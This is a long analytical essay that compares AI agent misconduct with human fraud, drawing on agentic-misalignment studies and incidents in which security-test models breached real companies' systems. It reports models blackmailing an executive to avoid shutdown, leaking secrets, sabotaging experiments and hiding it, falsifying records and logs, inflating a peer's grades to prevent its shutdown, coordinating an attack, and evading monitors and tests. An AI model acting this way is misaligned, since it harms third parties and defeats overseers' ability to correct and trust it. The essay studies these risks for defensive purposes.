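In the best-known scenario, the model faced both a plan to replace it and a new company direction that conflicted with the goal in its instructions. The emails also revealed that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was having an affair. In a run that VentureBeat described, Claude learned that the company would wipe it at 5 p.m. and threatened to tell the board and others about the affair unless Johnson cancelled the wipe.

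With both pressures present, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The results chart on Willison's blog shows Gemini 2.5 Pro at 95%. In another scenario, the agent worked for a military contractor and could leak defence blueprints. All 16 models leaked confidential documents in at least some runs. In a third, deliberately extreme scenario, most models cancelled an emergency alert and left the executive to die.

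Removing one of the pressures did not eliminate the misconduct. Some models still blackmailed Johnson when their replacement would have had the same goals, which left the threat of replacement as the only pressure. Models also leaked documents when they faced a goal conflict but no threat of replacement.

The researchers then added explicit prohibitions, including one against using personal affairs as leverage, and blackmail fell from 96% of runs to 37%. Crane similarly concluded from the PocketOS deletion that written instructions are only advice to a model. Wright told VentureBeat that the experiments had left out other safeguards that could have stopped the harm, such as having a person or a second model check the agent's messages.

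### Pressure, opportunity and rationalisation

The criminologist Donald Cressey interviewed imprisoned embezzlers for *Other People's Money* (1953). He concluded that trusted people stole when they had a money problem they felt unable to share, saw a way to solve it secretly through their job, and could justify the theft to themselves, for example by calling it a loan. Later writers condensed this into the "fraud triangle" of pressure, opportunity and rationalisation.

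*AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied the triangle to AI agents. The researchers wrote 35 workplace scenarios across seven industries and ran ten models 25 times on each. Every scenario contained a threat to the agent, such as a planned shutdown or the loss of a tool, and an opportunity to misbehave. The researchers then removed the threat, the opportunity or both. The table gives the percentage of runs with misconduct for six of the models.

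| Model | Threat and opportunity | Threat only | Opportunity only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.1 | 34.9 | 34.5 | 0.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.3 | 9.5 | 31.2 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 18.5 | 5.0 | 20.2 | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.0 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Averaged over the ten models, the misconduct rate was 24% with both the threat and the opportunity, 17% with only the opportunity, 8% with only the threat and 0.5% with neither. Removing the opportunity therefore cut misconduct by two-thirds, compared with less than a third for removing the threat. This should encourage employers, because limiting an agent's access is easier than keeping it from ever reading about its own replacement. Another model, GPT-5 mini, scored the runs. Its scores agreed fairly well with a human expert's, but it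 sometimes misclassified neutral phrases as malicious.

Opportunity means much the same for an agent as for a bookkeeper, but pressure only partly carries over. In the ACFE's survey, 12% of fraudsters feared losing their job, the nearest human equivalent to an agent facing a planned shutdown. Far more had money troubles, which an agent doesn't have. Still, models do respond internally to pressure. The Decoder reported an Anthropic experiment in which strengthening an internal pattern associated with despair made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more likely to blackmail, while strengthening one associated with calm made it less likely to.

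Criticism for repeated failure can push a model to cheat more than a threat of shutdown does. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave models 20 small programming tasks, each with one test that contradicted the written specification, so no honest solution could pass every test. Among the three models that cheated in the main experiment, a message about repeated failure and criticism raised the cheating rate from 68% to 86%, while a threat of shutdown left it at 67%. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating, but agents encounter repeated failure far more often than threats of shutdown.

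*The AI-Fraud Diamond* (2025) argues that the pressure to commit fraud lies with the organisation, where people who need to meet targets may set up an AI system to deceive customers or regulators. The ACFE found excessive pressure from within the organisation in 5% of all its cases but in 16% of financial statement frauds. An agent that prepares the accounts could pass on that pressure without any motive of its own.

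Models write something close to rationalisation. Before one blackmail attempt, Grok 3 Beta called the plan "risky and unethical" but cited the threat and the lack of time as reasons to go ahead. In separate written dilemmas, Ozer and Nti found an average of 3.23 kinds of excuse in answers where the model chose a shortcut and 0.02 in honest ones. But they had told the models to assume human impulses, so the models may simply have reproduced how people talk about cheating.

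An embezzler needs an excuse to go on feeling honest, but a model probably doesn't. Zhang and colleagues checked each model's reasoning for four conditions: recognition of the threat, recognition of the opportunity, recognition that acting on it was wrong, and a justification for the choice. Gemini 3 Flash misbehaved in 55% of runs but met all four conditions in only 30%. So in at least a quarter of its runs, it misbehaved without the full reasoning that the fraud triangle predicts.

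### Harm without personal gain

None of the agents in these experiments stood to gain money, and this affects how much a company might lose. A thief's needs and fear of discovery put some limit on what they take. When an agent causes harm to finish a task or avoid replacement, the loss depends on what it damages along the way. Blackmailing an executive may cost the company little directly, while leaking a weapon design could ruin it.

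An agent can also do harm on its employer's behalf. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tests agents in situations where the company's interests conflict with the law. Its authors think earlier work neglected such conflicts. If an agent hides a fraud from investors, the company's own assets may be untouched, so controls designed to protect them won't detect the fraud.

### How newer models behave

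Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in late 2025, has had a perfect score on the original blackmail test. Anthropic traced the earlier models' failures mainly to its safety training, which was almost entirely ordinary chat and included no tool use.

Anthropic first trained a model on examples of it behaving well in situations like the test, but misconduct fell surprisingly little, from 22% to 15%. When Anthropic rewrote those examples to explain the values behind the model's decisions, the rate fell to 3%. Anthropic got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which a user faced the dilemma and asked the model for advice. This result is more reassuring because those conversations were so different from the test that the model is less likely to have learned only how to pass it.

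The perfect scores need qualifying because Anthropic did not trust results from these scenarios to represent how Haiku 4.5 would behave in a similar real situation. In the model's system card, which Willison quoted, Anthropic declined to publish full results because the model's output had often identified the scenarios as tests.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) looked for new failures. In one scenario, a founder closing a start-up asks an agent to tidy a file that lists a $35,000 payment to the founder's account. The founder says the entry is outdated, but other documents suggest it isn't. In one run, GPT-5.5 replaced the line with a generic reserve but later refused to rewrite the board minutes. In another run, the same model warned the investors without permission.

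A second scenario placed the agent in an AI laboratory that was running an experiment it had objected to. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced the experiment's data with zeros and reported success. It admitted this only when the project leader asked direct questions. The researchers ran each scenario 20 times per model, with these results for seven of them:

| Model | Runs in which it altered records to hide the fraud | Runs in which it interfered with the experiment |
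|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | 20 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17 | 5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 11 |

In most cases of interference, the agent told the team what it had done. Gemini 3.1 Pro hid its interference in 11 runs and Kimi K2.6 in one. In a third scenario, about a misleading safety claim, agents rarely leaked confidential information. Claude Opus 4.7 sent it outside the company in three of 20 runs, and no other model did so more than once.

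These figures show that a model's good behavior in one situation may reveal little about its behavior in another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never misbehaved in the AM-Bench scenarios and never altered the founder's records, but it interfered with the experiment in more than half of its runs. The figures are not a fair ranking of the models, because the researchers developed the scenarios by trying them on some models more than others.

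Asking a model what it would do is even less informative, because models that give the same answers can behave differently. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the shortcut in all 200 of Ozer and Nti's written dilemmas, then cheated in 103 of 120 attempts at the programming tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also rejected every shortcut in the dilemmas, and they never cheated in 240 attempts at the tasks.

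Ozer and Nti also found a simple remedy. In one added sentence, they instructed the agent to follow the specification if a test contradicted it, leave that test failing and explain the conflict. No agent cheated in any of the 280 further attempts, including those by models that had previously cheated most of the time. This may have worked so much better than the 2025 prohibition partly because it gave agents an acceptable way to fail instead of only forbidding certain behavior, though the models and tasks were also different.

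### Whether the scenarios are too contrived

Fortune (2025) reported that the original blackmail test left the model with only two real options, accepting replacement or trying blackmail. A human employee could complain to a manager, consult a lawyer or look for another job. A researcher quoted in thezvi's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment* says that every detail helped steer models towards seeing harm as their only option. A 96% blackmail rate in such a scenario therefore does not show how often an office agent will blackmail anyone.

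But contrivance does not fully explain the results. The researcher added that prompts tuned for Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked unchanged on models from four other developers, so the behaviour was not specific to one company's training. Zhang and colleagues left out the urgent deadlines and let agents discover the threat during routine work, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still misbehaved in 62% of runs.

In 2025, Lynch and colleagues said they had seen no such behaviour in actual use. They now cite a similar real incident. After a volunteer rejected an autonomous agent's proposed code, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind.

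Martin and Mercer raise a different doubt, that apparent deceit may result from ambiguous prompts and patterns in the training data. The cheating stopped when Ozer and Nti added a sentence that made the instructions clearer, which gives this some support. But in 97% of 467 cheating attempts, the agents recognised in their reasoning that the test conflicted with the specification, and in 34% they described their own approach as a hack or cheating.

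The office experiments also had no human comparison group, so an employer can't use them to judge whether an agent is riskier than a person. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026), a study of investment advice, did include people. Before anyone put pressure on them, the human participants endorsed fraudulent high-risk investments 13% to 14% of the time, while seven AI models never did. Under pressure, the people also dropped their warnings more often than the models did. Giving advice is easier than resisting a threat to oneself, but the result is a reminder that the person who would otherwise do the agent's job is also fallible.

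### Models that suspect a test

The more serious objection is that a model may behave well because it suspects a test. In the 2025 experiments, researchers asked Claude to judge whether the situation was real. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs it judged to be real and 6.5% of those it judged to be a test. This doesn't prove that suspicion caused the restraint, because details of a run could have affected both.

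Later models often say they suspect they are being tested. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment. Anthropic still considered the model safe but said its test scenarios urgently needed to be more realistic. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess one model's alignment because the model so often said it was in a test.

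Researchers have tested the cause more directly by changing the model's internal activity. In the blackmail scenario, suppressing patterns linked to ideas such as "fake" and "simulation" reduced the share of runs in which the model called the situation a test from 71% to 3%, according to the paper that thezvi quotes in *No Space Like J-Space*. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%, according to Lynch and colleagues. So the model had avoided some misconduct because it suspected a test, but the rate stayed far below Opus 4's 96%, which suggests that most of the improvement was real. But changing a model's internal activity can have other effects, so 7% may not be its true rate when it believes a situation is real.

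Agents that suspect they are being tested don't always behave better. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the laboratory's experiment in seven of the 12 runs in which it mentioned a possible test, and in four of the eight in which it didn't. Twenty runs are too few to show a difference in either direction.

Some models also cheat less during ordinary work when told that someone will review it. When Ozer and Nti told agents that a human auditor would check every file change, GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating fell from 97% to 75%, and Kimi K3's fell from 95% to 43%. The rates for three other models barely changed. An employer can use this effect by truthfully telling agents that someone will review their work. For the same reason, results from a closely watched trial may not hold once the monitoring stops.

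Better tests can reduce the problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute runs tasks from real use in its test environment to find out whether the task or the environment reveals that it is a test. The institute also counts how often models mention a test unprompted, and asks them to tell test transcripts from real ones. A model that can't tell them apart when asked is less likely to be adjusting its behaviour without saying so.

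### What a clean result is worth

By the rule of three used earlier, 20 runs without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate as high as about 15%. A thousand clean runs would lower that limit to 0.3%, but only for situations like the test, and only if the model behaves the same way outside it. When researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's suspicion, a 7% rate appeared, which is more than 20 times that limit, and running the same recognisable test more often would not have revealed it.

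Suppose an employer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model would deliberately misuse its access (all numbers here are invented). If a simulated office test would expose 95% of such models, a pass lowers the chance to about 0.6%. If half of the bad models recognise the test and behave well, the test exposes only 47.5% of all bad models, and a pass lowers the chance to 5.5%. A pass therefore reduces the expected loss from deliberate misuse by 94% in the first case, but by only 45% in the second.

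Tests of this kind also do little to reduce losses from other causes. If deliberate misuse by the agent accounts for $200,000 of an expected annual loss of $1 million, and errors and hijacking account for the rest, a 45% reduction in misuse saves $90,000, or 9% of the total. Even a perfect test would save at most 20%. These shares are hypothetical, but neither the PocketOS deletion nor the Binance theft began with deliberate misuse by a model.

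A failed test is often more informative than a pass. An employer that sees a model alter the founder's records in all 20 runs has good reason not to let it keep the books, even if the scenario is flawed. A pass is a reason to prefer one model to another and to start a trial with narrow access. It doesn't change the most harm the model could do, which narrower access would reduce whether or not the model recognised the test.

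## AI models that entered real companies' systems: many copies acting alike

Human colleagues usually have to agree before they steal together, but copies of a model can act alike without agreeing, because a flaw that a test misses in one copy is present in every other copy. Between July and September 2026, several AI companies disclosed that models taking security tests had broken into the systems of real organisations. At Anthropic, four copies of one model separately mistook the same real company for a fictional target. At OpenAI, about 1,200 agents that should have worked alone found one another, and roughly 700 of them joined an attack.

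### What accomplices add to a human fraud

Three or more people took part in 31% of the frauds in the ACFE's survey. The median loss was $324,000 for these groups, $125,000 for pairs and $55,000 for people acting alone. The typical fraud lasted a year regardless of how many people took part, so the larger groups stole faster. The extra people may not have caused all of the difference in losses, since stealing millions may require more people from the start.

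Median losses were highest when the accomplices were outside the organisation. The median loss was $372,000 when customers took part, $240,000 with vendors and $200,000 with other employees. A dishonest vendor can confirm a false invoice, so an employer that checks its own records against the vendor's will find no discrepancy.

A human organiser also has to find willing accomplices, give them a share of the money and trust them not to talk. The survey's median durations show no sign that larger groups come to light sooner, even though any member can boast or confess. This may be partly because a colleague who refuses and reports the invitation ends the scheme before it becomes a group fraud. Copies of a model need no share of the money, and they can act alike without any invitation.

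### Seven test runs that reached real systems

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and into another company's systems. Two days later, Anthropic began to review its own security tests, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In these tests, a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open.

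Anthropic searched 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had entered real organisations' systems. In August it found a seventh, dating from January, while collecting records for an independent review by METR. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious. Anthropic examined the cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026).

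| Model | Runs | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's | No run stopped because the company was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into unrelated systems after its target shut down | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
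| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Entered an outsider's system after making its own target unreachable | The model used up its computing budget |

Only one of the seven runs stopped because the model recognised that it was attacking a real company, and that may have been luck. When Anthropic replayed the run from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts, so if 100 copies had reached the same point, about 94 would have carried on for at least ten more actions. The early Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times because it could not reach its target, not out of concern for anyone else. A second misconfiguration blocked its attempts to quit, and it went on to attack an outsider.

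Nobody at Anthropic noticed any of this at the time. Each run took between 10 and 34 hours of work, but Anthropic discovered the earliest cases in its July review about three months after they happened, and the January case about seven months after. Two of the three organisations in the July disclosure had not detected the intrusions before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third. The only quick response came from the public registry where Mythos 5 had published its package. The registry's automatic checks removed the package within about an hour.

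In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told that everything around them was simulated. It later concluded it had relied too heavily on the beliefs the models stated in their reasoning. Its September assessment found recklessness as well as biased reasoning, in which a model explained away evidence that its surroundings were real. Opus 4.7 recognized that the company was real but assumed it had permission to attack. In replays, it questioned that permission in its reasoning only 1.5% of the time.

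Anthropic found no attempt to hide the actions, coordinate with other agents or pursue a goal beyond the exercise. When researchers paused the run and questioned Mythos 5, it acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers it had been told were private and 13% of other answers, which is a weak sign of reticence. Even so, these cases look much more like reckless pursuit of a task than like fraud. No model had altered the logs, and the evidence in them went unnoticed for months because nobody had read them.

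Other developers had similar incidents. Meta reported a breach during testing (Eastland, *OpenAI's models secretly joined forces months ahead of hacking Hugging Face*), and Google confirmed one in September. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK's AI Security Institute also reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a test. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

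### A shared disposition needs no conspiracy

The four copies of Opus 4.7 each drew the same wrong conclusion without planning anything together. They had the same weights and the same misleading instructions, and they could reach the same real company. Anthropic selected these runs because they contained an attack, so they can't be used to estimate how often a copy would make the mistake.

The runs alone also don't show whether the model or the situation was to blame. A human security tester who had been assured that nothing was real might have attacked the company too. Anthropic's replays help separate the two explanations. Researchers restored three of the runs to just before an important step and let various models choose the next action. The table gives the approximate percentage of replays in which the model went ahead with that step.

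| Moment in the original run | Original model | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 commits to publishing the package | 77 | 0 | 15 |
| The internal model turns to neighbouring systems | Nearly 100 | Nearly 100 | 25 |
| Opus 4.7 discovers the real company | 83 | About 50 | 18 |

In the replays, a copy of the original model usually repeated the original choice, while Mythos 5.1 usually didn't. This suggests that much of the problem came from the model's weights. But Opus 5 always held back in the first situation and almost always went ahead in the second, so using a different model doesn't guarantee a different decision. Each replay also covered only one step, and the newer models were continuing work that another model had begun.

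Training can create this kind of disposition in every copy of a model at once. Anthropic found no single cause for the biased reasoning, but it suspects that reward hacking explains much of why some models are more prone than others to break out of test environments. Reward hacking means earning a reward in training in a way the designers did not intend. In a simplified simulation of the OpenAI incident, none of eight ordinary Claude models attacked the outside company, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained in conditions that encouraged reward hacking did so in 38% of runs.

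### Copies that found one another

The OpenAI incident did involve coordination. In July 2026 the company launched tens of thousands of agents on a very difficult security test and meant each to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them shared an unauthorised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find clues about how the test was scored. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators writes that they had expected something much simpler, such as an attack started by a single agent or a test designed for several agents.

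These agents recruited accomplices with almost no effort. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 had joined the board. They had a common interest because most were stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from a group of 198 tasks that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved.

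Some agents ran experiments that could have ruined their own results to gather information for the rest, which a human thief has little reason to do. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reported that the agent that started the board passed its work to a successor with more computing power as its own budget ran down. That successor became the main organiser and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. But agents also duplicated and obstructed one another's work, and some ignored requests to pause.

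Unlike the Claude models, these agents also tried to conceal what they did. They believed an automated scorer would read the records of their work, so they looked for ways to falsify those records. Wijk and colleagues found successful falsifications, all small in scale, in about 7% of the records they evaluated. Anthropic's finding of recklessness without concealment therefore applies to its own seven runs and can't be assumed to hold for other models.

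The first message between agents dates from 12 May, and an internal team at OpenAI saw signs of both the messaging and the forbidden internet access later that month. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not understand the importance of those observations. In the fraud survey's terms, someone had noticed the problem, but the information had not reached the people who could have acted on it.

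An automated alert led OpenAI to investigate on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion. An independent researcher later found evidence that the agents had been probing Hugging Face since 13 May, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*.

### Two approvers with the same blind spot

Suppose a company uses one agent to check each payment and another to approve it, and each misses 5% of the bad ones. If their mistakes are independent, 0.25% of bad payments get past both (5% × 5%). If they always make the same mistakes, 5% get past both, because the second agent catches nothing the first one missed.

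Most real pairs will be somewhere in between. If p is the rate at which each approver misses bad payments, and ρ is the correlation between their misses (0 for independent, 1 for identical), then:

chance that both miss = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With p at 5% and ρ at 0.6, this comes to 0.0025 + 0.6 × 0.0475 = 0.031, or 3.1%. That is 12 times the rate for independent approvers. Once the first agent has missed a bad payment, the second misses it 62% of the time instead of 5%.

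Adding more copies may barely help. For example, a correlation of 0.6 can arise when all the approvers make the same judgement in 60% of cases and independent judgements in the rest. Even a hundred such approvers would all miss 3% of the bad payments. Adding a much less accurate second approver could work better if its errors were independent of the first's. If it missed 20% of bad payments, both approvers would miss only 1%.

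Measurements suggest that models with independent errors are hard to find. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Agreement was substantially higher when the models came from the same developer, shared an underlying design, or were individually more accurate. A company that replaces both approvers with more accurate models may therefore reduce p but increase ρ.

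This measure can't be used directly in the formula, because a multiple-choice question has several wrong answers, while an approver who should refuse a payment can go wrong in only one way. Models may also agree partly because one wrong answer is closer to the truth than the others. But the researchers found similar patterns with other measures of agreement.

An approver's judgment depends on the information it receives as well as on its weights. During its run, Mythos 5 clearly treated incoming evidence as a sign of the real internet after only about 1% of its actions. When Anthropic showed the same evidence to fresh copies of Mythos 5, one piece at a time and without the history, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. So one copy can usefully check another if it starts from the raw evidence, as Swanson did in Dixon.

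A model's written reasoning can mislead an AI monitor that reads it. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors, based on Opus 4.8, would have caught the incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning persuaded it that the environment was simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. In the internal model's run, however, the monitor raised the alarm only because the model had written about the harm it was causing. A company could run checks both with and without the reasoning.

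Approvers that talk to each other can lose their independence too. At OpenAI, one agent hesitated because running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. Another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. OpenAI concluded that its agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents.

### Whether models report or protect one another

Tips from employees expose about a quarter of the frauds in the ACFE's survey, so it matters whether an agent would report another agent. Some experiments suggest it might protect the other agent instead. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested eight models in situations where another model faced a shutdown. In one test, an agent had to grade a second agent's poor work, and an honest grade would have led the company to shut the second agent down.

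All eight models sometimes acted to protect the other model. They inflated grades, switched off the shutdown mechanism, pretended to comply or copied the other model's weights to a safe place. The rates varied widely, up to 99%. The models were more protective when the two had worked well together, but they sometimes protected the other model even when it had been uncooperative.

Google DeepMind has cautioned that prompts that stress a goal may cause results like these. Dawn Song, who led the study, told Fortune (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026) that the prompts included nothing about protecting another model. The agents learned about their relationship with that model from documents they came across during the task.

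A replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, supports the main finding but suggests a different explanation. It tested five of the models and found the same direction of effect in most scenarios, though the rates for one model differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. It then replaced the threatened AI with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad review. Across the four models tested this way, the agents protected the person about as often as the AI. The behaviour may therefore be closer to a manager's reluctance to write a damning appraisal than to loyalty among machines. Even if that motive is less sinister, employers who rely on the agents' appraisals still get false ones.

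Models do report other models when asked. In its wider search, Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million records, and Claude found all four incidents again. Researchers also showed nine models the step at which Mythos 5 committed to its plan and asked whether the reasoning was biased. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 answered yes almost every time. Mythos 5, which was judging the reasoning of another copy of itself, answered yes in only about 23% of cases, the lowest rate of the nine.

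An unprompted report is closer to a human tip, but it can be unwelcome. In one of the office experiments described earlier, GPT-5.5 warned a company's investors without permission. An employer that wants its agents to raise concerns should probably give them an internal channel and tell them to use it, as many employers do for staff.

### Insiders who outnumber their employer

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans* that AI agents combine the hard parts of securing a system against its users and against its own engineers. A company like Facebook has a huge number of users, but each can do very little, so automatic rules can contain them. Its engineers need much broader access, but there are far fewer of them, so they can review one another's code and jointly approve sensitive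 commands. An engineer who keeps testing these controls also risks dismissal or arrest. Agents that do engineers' work may need the same access while outnumbering the people who check them.

Shlegeris is not certain that agents will need such broad access, and several replies to the post dispute that they will. A company could let one agent write code, another review it and a third control sensitive data. One commenter doubted that companies would do this, because a single agent that does the whole job is cheaper and easier to build. Another answered that human developers would also work faster with unrestricted access, but most companies still don't give it to them. Narrow permissions may even suit agents better than people, because agents can request access to one record at a time without fatigue.

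Dividing the work limits what each agent can reach, but it doesn't make the agents independent. One commenter pointed out that an accountant and an electrician would struggle to agree on a fraud, but much less so if they shared a brain. To get the full benefit of separate roles, a company would need to assign them to different models, or at least to copies that work from different evidence.

The OpenAI incident supports Shlegeris's concern about numbers, even though the agents began with only the permissions they needed to install software. They gained more access by sharing what they discovered. The human investigators were also heavily outnumbered. They had to examine about 1,300 very long records as well as the messages, and leave much of the reading to AI agents they considered often unreliable.

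### Correcting every copy at once

Shared weights also give the employer an advantage. An investigator who catches one member of a fraud ring still has to find the others, but a developer who finds a flaw in one copy can withdraw every copy. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it began its review. OpenAI eventually locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

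A change in the instructions can reach every copy just as quickly. In the original run, Anthropic's internal model looked for other systems to attack after discovering that its target had shut down. When researchers told the model that it could end a broken task without penalty, it gave up within four turns of that discovery in every replay.

A widely shared flaw is also easy to detect once someone tests for it. In a simulated version of the security exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. At that rate, just two runs would have a 97% chance of exposing the problem. But before the incidents, Anthropic had never run a test that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and had no permitted solution.

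Retraining helps, though it may not remove all of the disposition. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in 31% and 33% of the simulated runs. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the tests were designed to provoke bad behaviour, and when the models concluded that the situation was fake, they were right. Still, any of the disposition that remains is present in every copy of the newer models.

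Withdrawing a model can disrupt far more work than dismissing one employee. One of the replies to Shlegeris compares a team of 100 developers with a team of 100 copies of a model. A company can dismiss a developer who repeatedly releases dangerous code and lose 1% of its team, but any remedy for one copy affects all 100. This gives a manager a strong reason to treat the first bad incident as an isolated fault. Keeping a second model ready, preferably from another AI company, would make it easier to switch off the first.

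OpenAI first responded to its agents with this kind of limited repair. After the outage in early July, its security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service the agents had been communicating through, which also erased their message board. The team did not yet know how the agents had been using the service, and the company restarted its tests with the same model. By 8 July, the day OpenAI finished the rebuild, the agents had a new message board.

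## Do fraud statistics understate or overstate an agent's largest possible loss?

The investigators who studied the attack on Hugging Face did not estimate the financial loss OpenAI's agents caused, and most accounts of other incidents with AI agents don't include an estimate either. An employer can estimate the largest loss an agent could cause from statistics on human fraud or from what the agent's own access would allow. The two estimates can differ by a factor of thousands.

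### The cases side by side

| Case | Cause | Value within reach | Loss rate | Time to stop | People or copies | How it came to light | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon, 1990–2012 | Theft by an official | City accounts, refilled by taxes | $210,000 a month | 21 years | 1 person | Stand-in saw a bank statement | 74% |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Faulty software | Billions in trades, with no working limit | $10.2 million a minute | 45 minutes | 1 server, then more | Staff saw the positions | Nothing reported |
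| Binance, 2026 | Outside attackers | Hot wallets, about 4% of reserves | $263 million a minute at first | 4 hours | One hacking group | Internal alert | 45% frozen or intercepted |
| PocketOS, 2026 | Agent's error and recklessness | Whole cloud account | Database gone in 9 seconds | Over before anyone could react | 1 agent | Founder noticed within minutes | All the data |
| ROME, 2025 | Disputed | Training processors | Not published | Not published | Several training runs | Firewall alert | Not published |
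| Claude security tests, 2026 | Recklessness | Outside systems on the internet | Not priced | Within runs of 10–34 hours | 7 separate runs | Search of old logs | Not priced |
| OpenAI's agents, 2026 | Coordinated rule-breaking | Shared credentials and outside systems | Not priced | About 10 weeks | About 700 in the attack | Automated alert | Not priced |

Several of the owners had underestimated what the actor could reach. Knight's position limit was not connected to its router, and Anthropic believed its test models had no internet access. Signs of trouble also often appeared well before anyone acted on them. Knight had 97 unread emails, and nobody opened the Claude logs for months.

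Different things limited the loss: the time to stop in Dixon and at Knight, and the value within reach at Binance and PocketOS.

Only the first three rows have a loss rate in money, and no AI agent caused the damage in any of them, so the table has no v for an agent emptying an account. The table also over-represents incidents that were too large or too public to keep quiet. Among organisations in the ACFE's survey that did not refer a fraud to the police, 35% gave fear of bad publicity as a reason.

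### Why the survey has no ceiling, even for people

Besides recording only what fraudsters took, the ACFE selects cases in ways that affect the typical case and the worst case differently.

Each examiner described the largest fraud they had investigated, and 29% of them had investigated more than 20 in two years. If an examiner handles 20 ordinary frauds, the largest has an even chance of being in the top 3.4% of all frauds. The true typical loss is therefore probably well below $104,000. But asking for the largest fraud does little to bring in the very worst cases, because the investigation also had to be complete and the culprit reasonably certain, and the biggest frauds may take the longest to investigate.

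Fraud statistics omit undetected frauds. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) estimated the missing share using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron. After the Enron scandal broke in 2001, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors and came under heavy suspicion. They compared how often older frauds then came to light at those companies and at companies with other auditors. If the extra scrutiny had exposed every fraud, and Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, the rate at other companies divided by the rate at Andersen's former clients would be the normal chance of detection.

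Dyck and colleagues estimate that a company's fraud has a 33% chance of being detected in normal times, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. This may be too high, since the extra scrutiny probably missed some frauds. The study covers alleged misreporting by large US public companies, so the rate for a bookkeeper's theft could be quite different. Using other researchers' estimates, Dyck and colleagues put the cost of a detected fraud at 25% of the company's market value and that of an undetected one at 11%. Undetected frauds each cost less, but there are twice as many, so they account for nearly half the total cost.

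The ACFE also caps the largest losses before it calculates a mean, giving every case in the top 2.5% (about 60 cases) the value at the 97.5th percentile. The ACFE doesn't publish that value, but it can't exceed $58 million, because 60 cases at a higher figure would by themselves push the mean above the reported $1,457,000. Société Générale, a French bank, lost $6 billion to fraudulent trading, according to *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2016). One such case would add about $2.5 million to an uncapped mean, more than all the other cases together. With the cap, it would count as $58 million at most.

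Capping makes sense for an organisation that wants a stable average and has promised its respondents anonymity, but it also removes the cases that are most useful for estimating the largest possible loss.

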